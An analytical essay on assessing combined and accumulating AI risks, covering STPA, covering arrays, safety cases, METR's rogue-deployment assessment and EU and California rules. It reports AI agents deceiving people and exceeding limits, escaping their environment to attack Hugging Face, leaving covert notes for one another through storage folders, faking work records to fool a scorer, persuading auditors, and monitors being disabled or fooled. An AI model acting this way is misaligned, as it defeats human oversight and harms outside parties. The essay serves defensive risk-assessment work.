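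Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that people usually describe catastrophic risks too vaguely, and tries to fix this by writing out the steps from hazard to harm. For example, a model that knows how to make biological weapons is a hazard, which could lead to a release and then to injuries and deaths. He does this for six risks, including a gradual loss of control. Writing out the steps makes it easier to find a place to intervene and to notice a missing step, but it doesn't show how likely any step is.

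Historians could object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid spread from one region to every economy. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent. Similarly, Ord sees no clear reason why civilisation couldn't continue even if extreme heat from climate change left only a third of the land habitable. The accumulative theory explains how societies might become fragile better than it explains why they would never recover.

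### Harms that cancel out

AI harms can also reduce one another. A dramatic accident may lead to stricter regulation that prevents other harms, and a society in crisis may be more wary of giving power to AI. Bales mentions both possibilities but sets them aside because he wants to study the cases that go most severely wrong. That is a reasonable way to describe a threat, but an estimate of the catastrophe's probability has to include these offsetting effects.

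Caution increased in the months after July 2026, as OpenAI tightened its security and Amodei called for a slower pace, but California's complaint alleges another escape in September. An early incident probably does the most good if it alarms people enough to change their behaviour but is small enough that institutions can still respond. Bales suspects that a real polycrisis would damage people's ability to act more than it would increase their caution.

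### Would one attack matter more?

An AI takeover or a single attack with an engineered disease might be so much worse than all the other harms that their slow accumulation hardly matters. In that case, a government with limited money should spend it on preventing those events directly.

Bales accepts that takeover could be the final step, and argues that a polycrisis would make it easier. If companies and governments had already given AI systems a great deal of power, the systems would need less skill to take the rest, and less desire for power to make the attempt worthwhile. He mentions a theory that South America was easier for the Spanish to conquer than North America because power in South America was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture more of it.

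Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 1% in a healthy society and 3% in one suffering a polycrisis, and that the chance of a polycrisis is 20%. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. Preventing the polycrisis would lower it to 1%, removing more than a quarter of the risk, even though every catastrophe in the example is a takeover. If the polycrisis raised the chance only to 1.1%, preventing it would remove about 2% of the risk, and money spent directly on preventing takeover would probably do more good. Nobody knows whether 3% or 1.1% is closer to the truth.

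Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the development of the most advanced AI, and a network of separate bodies to watch for accumulating harm in areas such as labour markets and the media. The two could compete for the same money and staff, but they don't otherwise conflict.

### Invented coefficients

Some risk models try to settle such questions by giving each pair of harms an "interaction coefficient", often written k:

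total harm = a + b + k × a × b

Suppose an analyst scores disinformation at 3 and unemployment at 4 on a ten-point scale, then adds the two scores plus k times their product. The total is 7 if k is 0, 13 if k is 0.5, and 19 if k is 1. If the analyst chose k without data, the total can't show whether the harms compound, because the analyst assumed the answer when choosing k.

The coefficient k also depends on the scoring scale. On a hundred-point scale, the same harms score 30 and 40. If k stays at 0.5, the total is 670, whereas the earlier total of 13 converts to 130. An analyst who takes k from another model therefore has to use that model's scale too.

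Measuring k properly requires the same four numbers as measuring any other interaction. Researchers can sometimes get these for agents by running thousands of tests, but a whole civilisation has only one history, and there is no world without these harms to compare it with. A model with an assumed k can still help researchers find which assumptions change the answer, if they try a wide range of values, including negative ones for harms that offset each other.

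### What would an accumulating crisis look like?

A growing list of AI harms would not by itself show that the harms are connected. Fraud, accidents and job losses could all increase simply because companies and governments use more AI, just as more cars bring more crashes and more noise.

A better sign would be that shocks of the same size do more damage, or take longer to recover from, in places that have already suffered other AI harms. Kasirzadeh draws the gradual route to catastrophe as a zigzag, in which society partly recovers after each shock but becomes more fragile over time. If the harms were unconnected, there might be more shocks, but recovery from each would take about as long as before.

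Cyberattacks offer one way to test whether AI harms use up a shared capacity to respond, because the same malicious program often hits many organisations at once. After a future attack like WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, researchers could compare how quickly hospitals recovered in regions that had recently been through other AI-related emergencies and in regions that had not. The regions would need to be similar in wealth, hospitals and use of AI, and the researchers would need to say in advance how large a difference would count. Slower recovery in the strained regions would support the idea of a shared capacity, while finding no difference would suggest that at least this link is weak.

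To test whether the loop through the AI companies is real, researchers would need monthly figures from several companies on automated research, the number of days spent on testing, and the share of agents' work that anyone reviews. If the loop is real, testing should get shorter after a competitor's release, and automation should speed up after oversight weakens. If automation instead slows down whenever oversight weakens, the companies have a check on the loop. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish figures like its own, which would provide some of this data but not the number of days spent on testing.

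## How can a review examine combinations without testing them all?

Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. For a coding agent, the conditions might include a long work budget, an open network, a stored password and a disabled monitor. Every extra condition doubles the number, so twenty give more than a million combinations. Few companies could test them all, but a company can choose tests that each cover many combinations and work out on paper which combinations are likely to be dangerous.

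### Every pair in six tests

Software testers often aim to cover every pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 pair settings. A single test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of the 180 at once. A set of tests that covers them all is called a covering array, and for ten yes-or-no conditions the smallest one has six tests, according to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. With the conditions labelled A to J, it looks like this:

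| Test | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F | G H I J |
| 2 | A B C G H I | D E F J |
| 3 | A D E G H J | B C F I |
| 4 | B D F G I J | A C E H |
| 5 | C E F H I J | A B D G |
| 6 | None | All |

Each condition is on in three of the first five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of conditions is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also on in some test while the other is off. The sixth test covers the case where both are off. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so an eleventh condition would require a seventh test.

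Covering larger groups takes more tests, but still far fewer than 1,024. For some of these groups, mathematicians knew only a range for the minimum number of tests.

| Combinations covered | Fewest tests for ten conditions |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every group of three | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every group of five | 48 to 56 |
| Every group of six | 96 to 116 |
| All ten together | 1,024 |

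The number of conditions it takes to cause a real failure determines how far down this table a tester should go. Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied this number with several colleagues. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) illustrates a two-condition failure with a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres a minute.

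Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, brought together evidence from several kinds of software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions to occur. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. A few conditions were also enough to cause the faults in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. Testing pairs missed more in the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

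NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering groups of four to six conditions, but warns that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. The figures from medical device recalls may make failures look simpler than they are, because 233 of the 342 recall reports on software-controlled devices did not give enough detail to count the conditions involved. Complicated failures are presumably harder to explain, so they may be more common among those reports.

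A covering array can reveal a dangerous combination without showing which conditions caused it. If the first test fails, any of the six conditions that were on could be responsible, alone or together. To find out whether two of them amplify each other, the tester has to hold the other eight fixed and take the epidemiologists' four measurements.

### Why agents need thousands of runs

Covering arrays work best when the same test always gives the same result. An AI agent may behave well a hundred times and break out of its environment on the next run. If the chance of a failure is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to make that chance no more than 5%:

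0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Each setting therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The six tests would take 18,000 runs, the 24 tests that cover groups of four would take 72,000, and all 1,024 combinations would take about three million. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total for that setting to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents around the time of the Hugging Face incident, so 18,000 runs is possible for a large company, but smaller companies may have to test only for more frequent failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs without a failure per setting, or 1,800 for the six tests.

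Many conditions also have more than two settings. If every condition has ten, such as ten work budgets, covering every pair takes at least 100 tests instead of six. Kuhn and colleagues suggest grouping values that should have the same effect, but a tester may not know whether two-hour and five-hour budgets belong in the same group.

Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events. An agent's work is a long series of events, and in the July incident some of the important ones happened in other agents' runs. The message board was dangerous because one agent had left something there before another arrived.

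A more basic problem is that a covering array includes only the conditions that the tester lists. At the start of 2026, a careful tester at OpenAI might have listed network access, long budgets and weak monitoring, but probably not the ability to send messages by naming folders.

### STPA, step by step

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such conditions. It is based on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control, and analysts can start it before the system is built. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. The agent can read and change private code, run experiments and use the web. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so a weaker model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious.

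The analyst begins with losses, outcomes the company or others will not accept. Mylius lists six, including legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation, and analyzes one of them, the theft of the company's code and research.

The next step is to identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. Mylius takes 18 from an existing threat model and again follows one as an example: the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. The opposite of each hazard is a rule that the system has to enforce. Here, the rule is that the agent must not send such data outside the company.

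The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. It includes people as well as software. In Mylius's example, the harness can wipe the agent's memory between tasks and ask the auditor to check a result. The "blue team", which runs the safeguards, can shut the agent down.

For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks four questions about how it could become unsafe. The answers for the shutdown command are:

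| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent goes on sending out data |
| What if someone gives it at the wrong moment? | The team acts only after the data has gone |
| What if someone gives it without good reason? | The team stops an agent that has leaked nothing |
| What if it lasts too long? | The agent stays off after the team has dealt with the problem |

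The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, all the equipment works and the blue team notices an attempted theft, but it delays the shutdown because research managers want an urgent job finished. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the managers, and the team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough. In another scenario, the agent talks the auditor into approving malicious code. This requires both a channel for persuasive messages and an auditor who can be persuaded, and reviewers who examined only the software would miss the second.

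Mylius also describes an agent that hides notes in ordinary files so that they survive the memory wipe. He published this in September 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in Artifactory. His agent writes to itself, while OpenAI's agents wrote to one another, but the designers make much the same mistake in assuming that agents will use a storage service only for work files. This is encouraging evidence for STPA, but it is only one case, and a long list of scenarios is likely to include something that resembles the next incident. STPA also does not identify which scenario that will be.

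### Does STPA find more than older methods?

In an older method called Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, reviewers consider how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. Mylius argues that such methods leave gaps because a system can become unsafe while every part works as designed, as the Mars Polar Lander probably did.

Mylius offers fairly thin evidence that STPA fills those gaps. He compares his results with another team's sketch of a safety case for the same imaginary agent and finds several causes of trouble that the sketch leaves out. But the other team did not intend its sketch to be complete, and he accepts that a different systematic method might have found the same causes.

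He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial suggests that STPA can find problems that Google's usual practice had missed, but it did not compare STPA with another method. John Thomas co-wrote both the report on the trial and the STPA handbook, so independent confirmation would be useful.

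A fairer test would hide several dangerous combinations in a practice system and give teams using different methods the same number of hours to find them. The organisers should also count false leads, because a method that flags every combination as dangerous would find all the hidden ones.

### Putting numbers on the scenarios

STPA produces scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Probabilistic risk assessment adds those estimates. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of each series of events that could damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI. Since AI systems have no long record of failures, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for instance within a factor of ten.

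The assessors look at what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They take one of these features at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level, and hold the rest fixed. They then take the features in pairs and ask whether each pair would open a new route to harm, amplify a known one or change its nature.

For groups of three or more factors, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest keeping a catalogue of threats that people already know or can imagine, rather than trying to cover every group. One example is an agent with strong reasoning, expert knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system. A review of pairs would miss a danger such as Willison's three permissions, but any good catalogue would include it because his warning is now well known. Both parts of the assessment would still miss a dangerous group of three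 that nobody has described yet.

Broad bands also limit what the final estimate can show. Suppose a harm requires three steps, and assessors estimate that each has a 1% to 10% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the company's limit is 1 in 100,000, the assessment can't show whether the system meets it. It can still show which steps the harm depends on and where better evidence would help most. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and on that basis they defend choosing breadth over precision.

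### Writing down what the safeguards share

A safety case organises the evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two.

Suppose a company claims that its agent will almost never leak private code, because a monitor catches 95% of attempts and a network filter blocks 95%. The company argues that a leak has to get past both, so only 1 attempt in 400 will succeed. This assumes that the monitor and the filter fail independently. If the company writes that assumption down, a reviewer can ask for evidence, and might find that a single stolen password can switch off both.

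At least one AI developer has left out this part of the argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer's promise that with several safeguards "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". The developer gives no specific reason to think its safeguards would be sufficient, and the paper scores it at 10% on that question.

The results of an STPA can supply the structure of a safety case. In Mylius's design, the claim that a system is safe rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, then control actions, then loss scenarios. The lowest level is evidence that a repair works. If the company later changes how it wipes the agent's memory, it can trace which claims depended on the old method.

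Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases. A company can make its argument easier by describing a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system, and one false claim may invalidate the whole argument. Writing down how safeguards depend on each other makes a false claim easier to find, but somebody still has to test the claims.

### Means, motive and opportunity

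METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a larger-scale example. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR private information about how they used and monitored the models.

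METR considered capabilities, alignment and safeguards together, much as a detective considers a suspect's means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

| Factor | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Means | Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. |
| Motive | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. METR knew of no flagrant attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
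| Opportunity | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled them with modest effort. |

METR noted that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, which makes his success less alarming. The agents had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and a monitor could read it, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very difficult. The agents' need to write out their reasoning was a weakness in their means that also reduced their opportunity, and separate tests of the agents and the monitors could not have shown this.

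METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The July attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents only a week after it ended, fits this reasonably well.

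In an update for its supporters, METR called its own assessment the most rigorous independent one of its kind to date. The conclusion contains no probabilities, so readers could disagree about how much risk "plausibly" implies. It also may not hold for long, because METR relied partly on the models being unable to do long reasoning without writing it down, and by September GPT-6 Astra could do much more without any written reasoning. METR recommends reviewing a whole company at regular intervals instead of assessing one model when the company releases it.

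### When should a wider review start?

A company with hundreds of agents can't review all of them in this depth, so it needs a rule for choosing. The attacks and incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest one that a project team could apply from a checklist. The company would start a wider review if an agent has any route out of its environment, including an indirect one through a shared service, and at least two of these conditions apply:

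- The agent has passwords or private data, or could find them.
- It reads material that strangers can write.
- It may work for longer than it did in any earlier test.
- It can leave something for another agent to read.
- Some of its tasks may be impossible.
- Someone has weakened or switched off a safeguard.

Willison's three permissions would trigger this rule because they combine a route out with the first two conditions. OpenAI's July test would have triggered it easily, since it had long budgets, reduced safeguards, a shared storage service and tasks that no model had solved. An agent with a route out and only one of the conditions would need only component checks.

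The rule may trigger too many reviews. For an agent with a route out, the six conditions can combine in 64 ways, and 57 of those would trigger a review. How many projects would need one depends on how common the conditions are, so a company should first try the rule on past projects and count how many it selects. If it selects nearly all of them, staff will soon treat the review as a formality.

The rule was based partly on the July incident, so it naturally fits that incident well, but the next one may involve a condition that isn't on the list. A company therefore also needs to start a review at any sign that agents are using a service in a way its designers did not intend. This second trigger would have started a wider review when OpenAI discovered the message board in late May, regardless of the checklist's result.

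### Who may stop the work?

The person on duty should be able to pause an agent without asking its project team. Otherwise the company risks the delay in Mylius's scenario, where security staff see the danger but can't overrule the research managers. Restarting the agent should require approval from someone outside the project, because the project team wants the result and so has a strong reason to accept a quick explanation.

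A company can't leave the decision to the agent either. Lu and Bengio compare how models behaved in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. After realising that their targets were probably real, one newer model stopped but an older one carried on. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept the code even after people had identified it as harmful.

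A pause can be worthwhile even when an incident is very unlikely. If a pause costs C and would prevent an incident costing L, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above C/L. If a pause costs $20,000 and an incident costs $20 million, for example, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 pauses would be false alarms, so a company that wants staff to use their power to pause can't criticise them each time a pause proves unnecessary.

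Pausing an agent can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave doctors unable to read them. STPA treats a needless or overlong shutdown as an unsafe action, so the team has to decide beforehand how to stop each task safely.

### Which changes reopen a review?

A review applies to a particular model, harness, set of safeguards and use, so the company should reopen it when any of these changes. But as Lee and colleagues point out, many AI products depend on another company's model, which the supplier can update without notice. A contract could require the supplier to give warning. Without one, the company needs a way to detect updates.

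A change in use matters even if nobody changes the software. The Patriot battery at Dhahran became dangerous because its crew ran it for much longer than its designers expected. Similarly, if reviewers assumed that an agent would work on two-hour tasks, they should reopen the review when customers start giving it overnight tasks.

Connecting systems also calls for a new review. Lu and Bengio describe the boundary of a safety assessment as relative, because an agent that a company has assessed with all its safeguards may become one component of a larger system. For instance, a coding agent and a customer-service agent might each have passed a thorough review. If the company then lets them share a memory, the new review has to cover both agents and the memory.

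Some changes will be too small to trigger a new review. One team might lengthen a time limit slightly, another might add a tool, and a third might relax a filter that was blocking honest users. Each review should therefore also have an expiry date, so that somebody eventually looks at all the small changes together.

### Cost, vagueness and responsibility

Wider reviews take skilled people away from other work and delay launches. Mylius says a company can start with one serious threat and one or two people, who could learn STPA within a few weeks if they already work in system safety. He also cites evidence that defects become much more expensive to fix late in development, so an early review may save time overall. Still, if a review takes five months, as Google's trial did, the company may have replaced the model before the review ends. Much of the work should still be useful, because a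 company's teams, permissions and shutdown procedures usually change less often than its models.

AI could do some of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined questions. Mylius mentions researchers who think companies should treat such uses as experimental until someone has shown that they work. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a model that helps review a similar agent may miss what the agent gets wrong.

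A review can also produce findings too vague to act on. "Commercial pressure may weaken oversight" is probably true of every AI company, but it gives nobody a task. A useful finding includes a scenario, the person who will deal with it, and a way to check the repair. The company can test Mylius's memory-wipe scenario by planting a piece of information in the agent's memory, wiping the memory, and checking whether any trace remains. Commercial pressure is harder to test for, but the company can rehearse an emergency and see whether the person on duty stops an important job.

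Responsibility may become less clear when many people share it. A team may test its filter less carefully if a review panel will look at the whole system later, just as Sagan feared that guards would relax when others were on duty. The panel may also assume that the team has tested the filter properly. To avoid this, each team should stay responsible for its own part, and one named person should decide whether to deploy the combined system.

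### Do such reviews prevent accidents?

There is little direct proof that thorough reviews prevent serious accidents. Such accidents are rare, and organisations that carry out thorough reviews probably differ from others in many ways, so comparing their accident rates would reveal little about the effect of the reviews. Wisakanto and colleagues take the use of probabilistic risk assessment by major regulators as evidence of its success, but it mainly shows that regulators trust the method. Google's trial offers more direct evidence, though the claim about the four incidents depends on a judgement made after the fact.

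The case for wider reviews therefore rests mostly on known failures that component checks could not have caught. Those failures are a reasonable basis for reviewing the most dangerous systems, where even a small reduction in risk could be worth months of work, but a weaker one for requiring the same review of every chatbot.

Component checks remain necessary. Kuhn and colleagues found that most of the failures they studied needed only one condition to trigger them. On the American warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero, which crashed the ship's network and disabled the ship. Running an ordinary test on that field would have been much quicker than studying the whole ship. Wider reviews also use the results of component checks. METR could not have judged the agents' means without testing their skills, and a safety case needs measurements of its safeguards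 to support its argument.

Even a component check depends on someone knowing how the component will be used. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because of one condition, a higher horizontal speed than the earlier Ariane 4's. Testing the guidance software at that speed could have found the fault, but someone first had to realise that the old software needed a new test.

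## Do laws and company safety frameworks require a review of combinations?

In 2025 the European Union and California adopted rules for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Neither requires a company to test combinations of conditions, but the European rules come fairly close to requiring a system-level review. California mostly lets the company decide what to review, then requires it to do what it said it would.

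The European rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm. The experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. The EU's AI Act is binding, and signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with it.

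California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties below apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Question | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer assess? | A model, including the systems people are likely to build with it | Whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and the risks of using it inside the company |
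| Must it consider how risks interact? | It must judge the overall risk as well as each separate risk, but can choose the method | No clause on this |
| Must it consider safeguards failing together? | It must allow for safeguards failing, but the clause doesn't mention shared causes | No clause on this |
| Who reviews? | Company staff, plus outside evaluators unless the company can justify doing without them | The developer, which must describe how it uses outsiders |
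| What triggers a new review? | New tools, more computing power, new uses, incidents and near misses, among others | A new or "substantially modified" model, as the developer defines it |

### Judging the overall risk

Every company that signs the Code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It may release the model only if it finds both the separate risks and the "overall systemic risk" acceptable.

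A company needs a limit on the overall risk even if its risks never interact. If it accepts a 1% chance per year of disaster from each of the four risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a year could be almost 4%. To keep the total to 1%, the company could allow each risk 0.25%. This works even if the risks are correlated, because the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the company must estimate each risk under the conditions in which people will use the model, which neither team did in the invented example of the coding agent.

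The Code doesn't explain how to calculate the overall risk or set a limit for it. It also lets companies rate each risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its summary of the process that a developer repeats it until all the identified risks are acceptable. A developer that worked only from that summary could approve each risk separately without considering the total.

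Under the Code, companies are supposed to consider whether a risk is "compounding or cascading", which the Code defines as being able to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. That definition describes a cascade but doesn't clearly cover amplification. Elsewhere, the Code defines a source of risk as a factor that can cause harm "alone or in combination with other factors". Its list of possible sources includes access to tools, computing power, weak human oversight, poor security, and collusion between models. Someone who went through this list before OpenAI's July test would have found several of the conditions that mattered, but the Code doesn't require anyone to consider these sources in combination.

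Companies must also leave a safety margin in case safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A company could do this for each safeguard separately and still greatly underestimate the risk. In the earlier example, three safeguards each miss 5% of harmful events. If the company assumes that each misses 10% and that they fail independently, it will expect all three to miss 0.1% of events. But if a tenth of each safeguard's real misses come from a cause shared by all three, the true figure is about 0.5%, five times as high.

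### Which changes count?

The Code's rules on new reviews are more useful for catching dangerous combinations. A company has to report its risk assessment to the EU's AI Office, and update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include giving the model new tools, giving it more computing power to work with, and building it into different systems. If the company plans to release a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the new assessment first. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

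The company must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument. Like the contracts engineers use to check parts separately, this requirement makes the company write down its assumptions. The Patriot's designers, for example, could have written that the system was safe to run for only a few hours at a time. The rule also covers weakening safeguards. The Code's examples of information to report include a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read, which is close to what happened with GPT-6 Astra.

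Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. If it gives an agent a longer work budget and an open network without changing the model, it could reasonably claim that it hasn't modified the model. It must review its general safety plan once a year, but that isn't the same as reviewing this agent.

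California's SB 53 is stronger than the Code on models that stay inside a company. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but OpenAI never planned to release the research model that ran most of the agents in the July attack. Before release, the Code requires lighter tests at points the company chooses, and a deeper assessment if the results call for one. SB 53 requires the developer's plan to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover how risks combine.

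### Holding companies to their own plans

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, to follow it. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* makes SB 53 sound weaker than it is by contrasting the AI Act's duties to manage risk with SB 53's requirement to publish a plan.

A company could therefore make a review of combinations legally binding on itself by putting the checklist from the previous section in its published plan. It would then have to carry out a wider review whenever an agent met the conditions. It could later drop the checklist, but if that was a material change, it would have to publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days. But a company takes on less legal risk by promising less. SB 53 requires the plan to cover certain topics, such as thresholds and cybersecurity,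 though a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep every promise vague.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out gradual harm, including most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Twenty unrelated incidents that each did $100 million of damage would cost $2 billion, but none would qualify.

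Another clause excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" from catastrophic risk, but only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If a model contributed materially to a disaster that also involved an insecure booking system, the developer couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the booking system.

### Would companies have to report an attack like July's?

The Code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so if the Code applied to the attack, the first report would have been due by 25 July. Later reports must include an analysis of the causes, any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns, which can include near misses. These reports could help researchers find dangerous combinations because they would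 describe several conditions from the same incident.

SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident. The first three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that the July attack caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to produce it. The July agents tried to fake records of their work during a hacking test, not a deception test. But they were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident was reportable.

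The early warnings would have been even harder to fit into SB 53. When OpenAI staff found agents using a message board in late May, nobody had been hurt and the attack was still weeks away. The Code gives a near miss as one example of a reason to update a model's risk assessment, though a company doesn't have to report each near miss separately.

### Why companies set thresholds by category

Companies also have their own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford University, examines the 2025 versions of these policies among many other sources. It finds that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company tests a model's abilities in a category such as biological weapons or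 AI research, and has to add safeguards if the result is high enough.

This approach has good reasons behind it. Specialists in biology can design a test for biological weapons without understanding everything else about the model. The company can set the threshold before it trains the model, when no launch deadline is influencing the decision. Afterwards, a board member or a regulator can check whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company did what it had promised. A rule such as "review any dangerous combination" would be much harder to enforce, because a company could always say that the combination hadn't looked dangerous.

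The main objection to capability thresholds is that they don't measure risk. Britain's nuclear industry limits risk directly, with a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year considered unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A capability threshold shows only that harm is possible, and Ziosi and colleagues criticise such thresholds for often neglecting the conditions that determine how likely the harm is. OpenAI's models, for instance, were far less likely to break in under normal product settings but were just as capable, so a test of their highest ability wouldn't have distinguished between the two setups.

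OpenAI's 2025 framework considered some tendencies as well as abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy provides for Risk Reports, which should allow more discussion of abilities and safeguards together than a pass-or-fail threshold does. But Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks paid less systematic attention to what a model has access to and how people use it, and that most tests examine one model by itself. A test of a model's hacking skill, for example, does not measure how readily hundreds of agents will join an attack that one of them starts.

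Defenders of thresholds could reply that companies should test for the worst case. If a model stays below the threshold with every safeguard off, the best tools and a very long work budget, it should also be safe in milder conditions. This is a good argument for worst-case testing, but it has two weaknesses. Testers have to know what the worst case is, and few would have thought of the July agents' message board. The test can also be dangerous. OpenAI was running one when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

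Thresholds can also miss risks that build up across the industry. Many companies ask how much risk a new model adds compared with an existing one, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk more than doubles after fifteen models. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heated water. A company can avoid the problem by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest release.

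A company can still keep thresholds as a minimum and add a wider review for systems that combine several risky conditions, including systems whose models have crossed no threshold.

### Who checks the company?

The Code recommends that a board committee oversee risk and that at least one senior executive monitor it without also running research or products. This should reduce the kind of conflict between research managers and security staff that Mylius describes.

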